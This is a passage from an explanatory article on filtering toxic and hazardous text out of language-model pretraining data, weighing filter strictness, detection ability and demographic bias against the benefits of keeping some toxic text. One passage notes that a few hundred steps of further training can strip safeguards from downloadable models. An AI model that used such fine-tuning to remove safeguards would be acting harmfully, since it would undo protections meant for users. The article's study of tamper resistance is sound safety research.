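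Strict filtering weakened the model's predictions to about the level of a model a third of its size. A milder threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents and barely changed the loss on the least toxic text. Combined with the output filter, the milder threshold still lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts to 0.16.

Filtering also protects models whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off a decoding method, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, are enough to undo existing safeguards. The paper's models, trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology, withstood up to 10,000 steps. Running the filter's classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The argument for filtering is weaker for insults because they are easier to teach a model than virology.

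### The case for keeping some toxic text

Developers who keep toxic text in pretraining data can use detoxification methods that need no outside classifier, and the 4chan experiment suggests that these methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text. The methods also remain usable if a company withdraws its scoring service, as with the closure of Perspective API, because a downloaded model keeps what it has learned.

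A model's ability to recognise toxic text also seems to depend on seeing such text in pretraining, and the amount of training text does not explain the effect. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, their strictest toxicity filter made detection worse, but a quality filter that removed more of the data (54%) improved it by 1.8%. The quality filter favoured text resembling books and Wikipedia, and books contain more profanity and sexual content than most other sources, so the remaining text may well have been more toxic on average.

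Filters also remove harmless text about particular groups of people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filtering strategies and found that they always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. This can make a model worse at predicting text about those groups. Welbl and colleagues' ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but their models trained on filtered text were worse on the sentences about women.

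A model can learn from toxic text without being trained to write it. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo on toxic text without rewarding it for predicting the toxic tokens. It recognised toxicity better and wrote less toxic text than a version trained on the same text in the ordinary way. As they raised the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a billion-token run, recognition kept improving, and the toxicity of the output rose much less than under ordinary training. They started from a nearly finished model, so we don't yet know whether the method works as well over a whole pretraining run.
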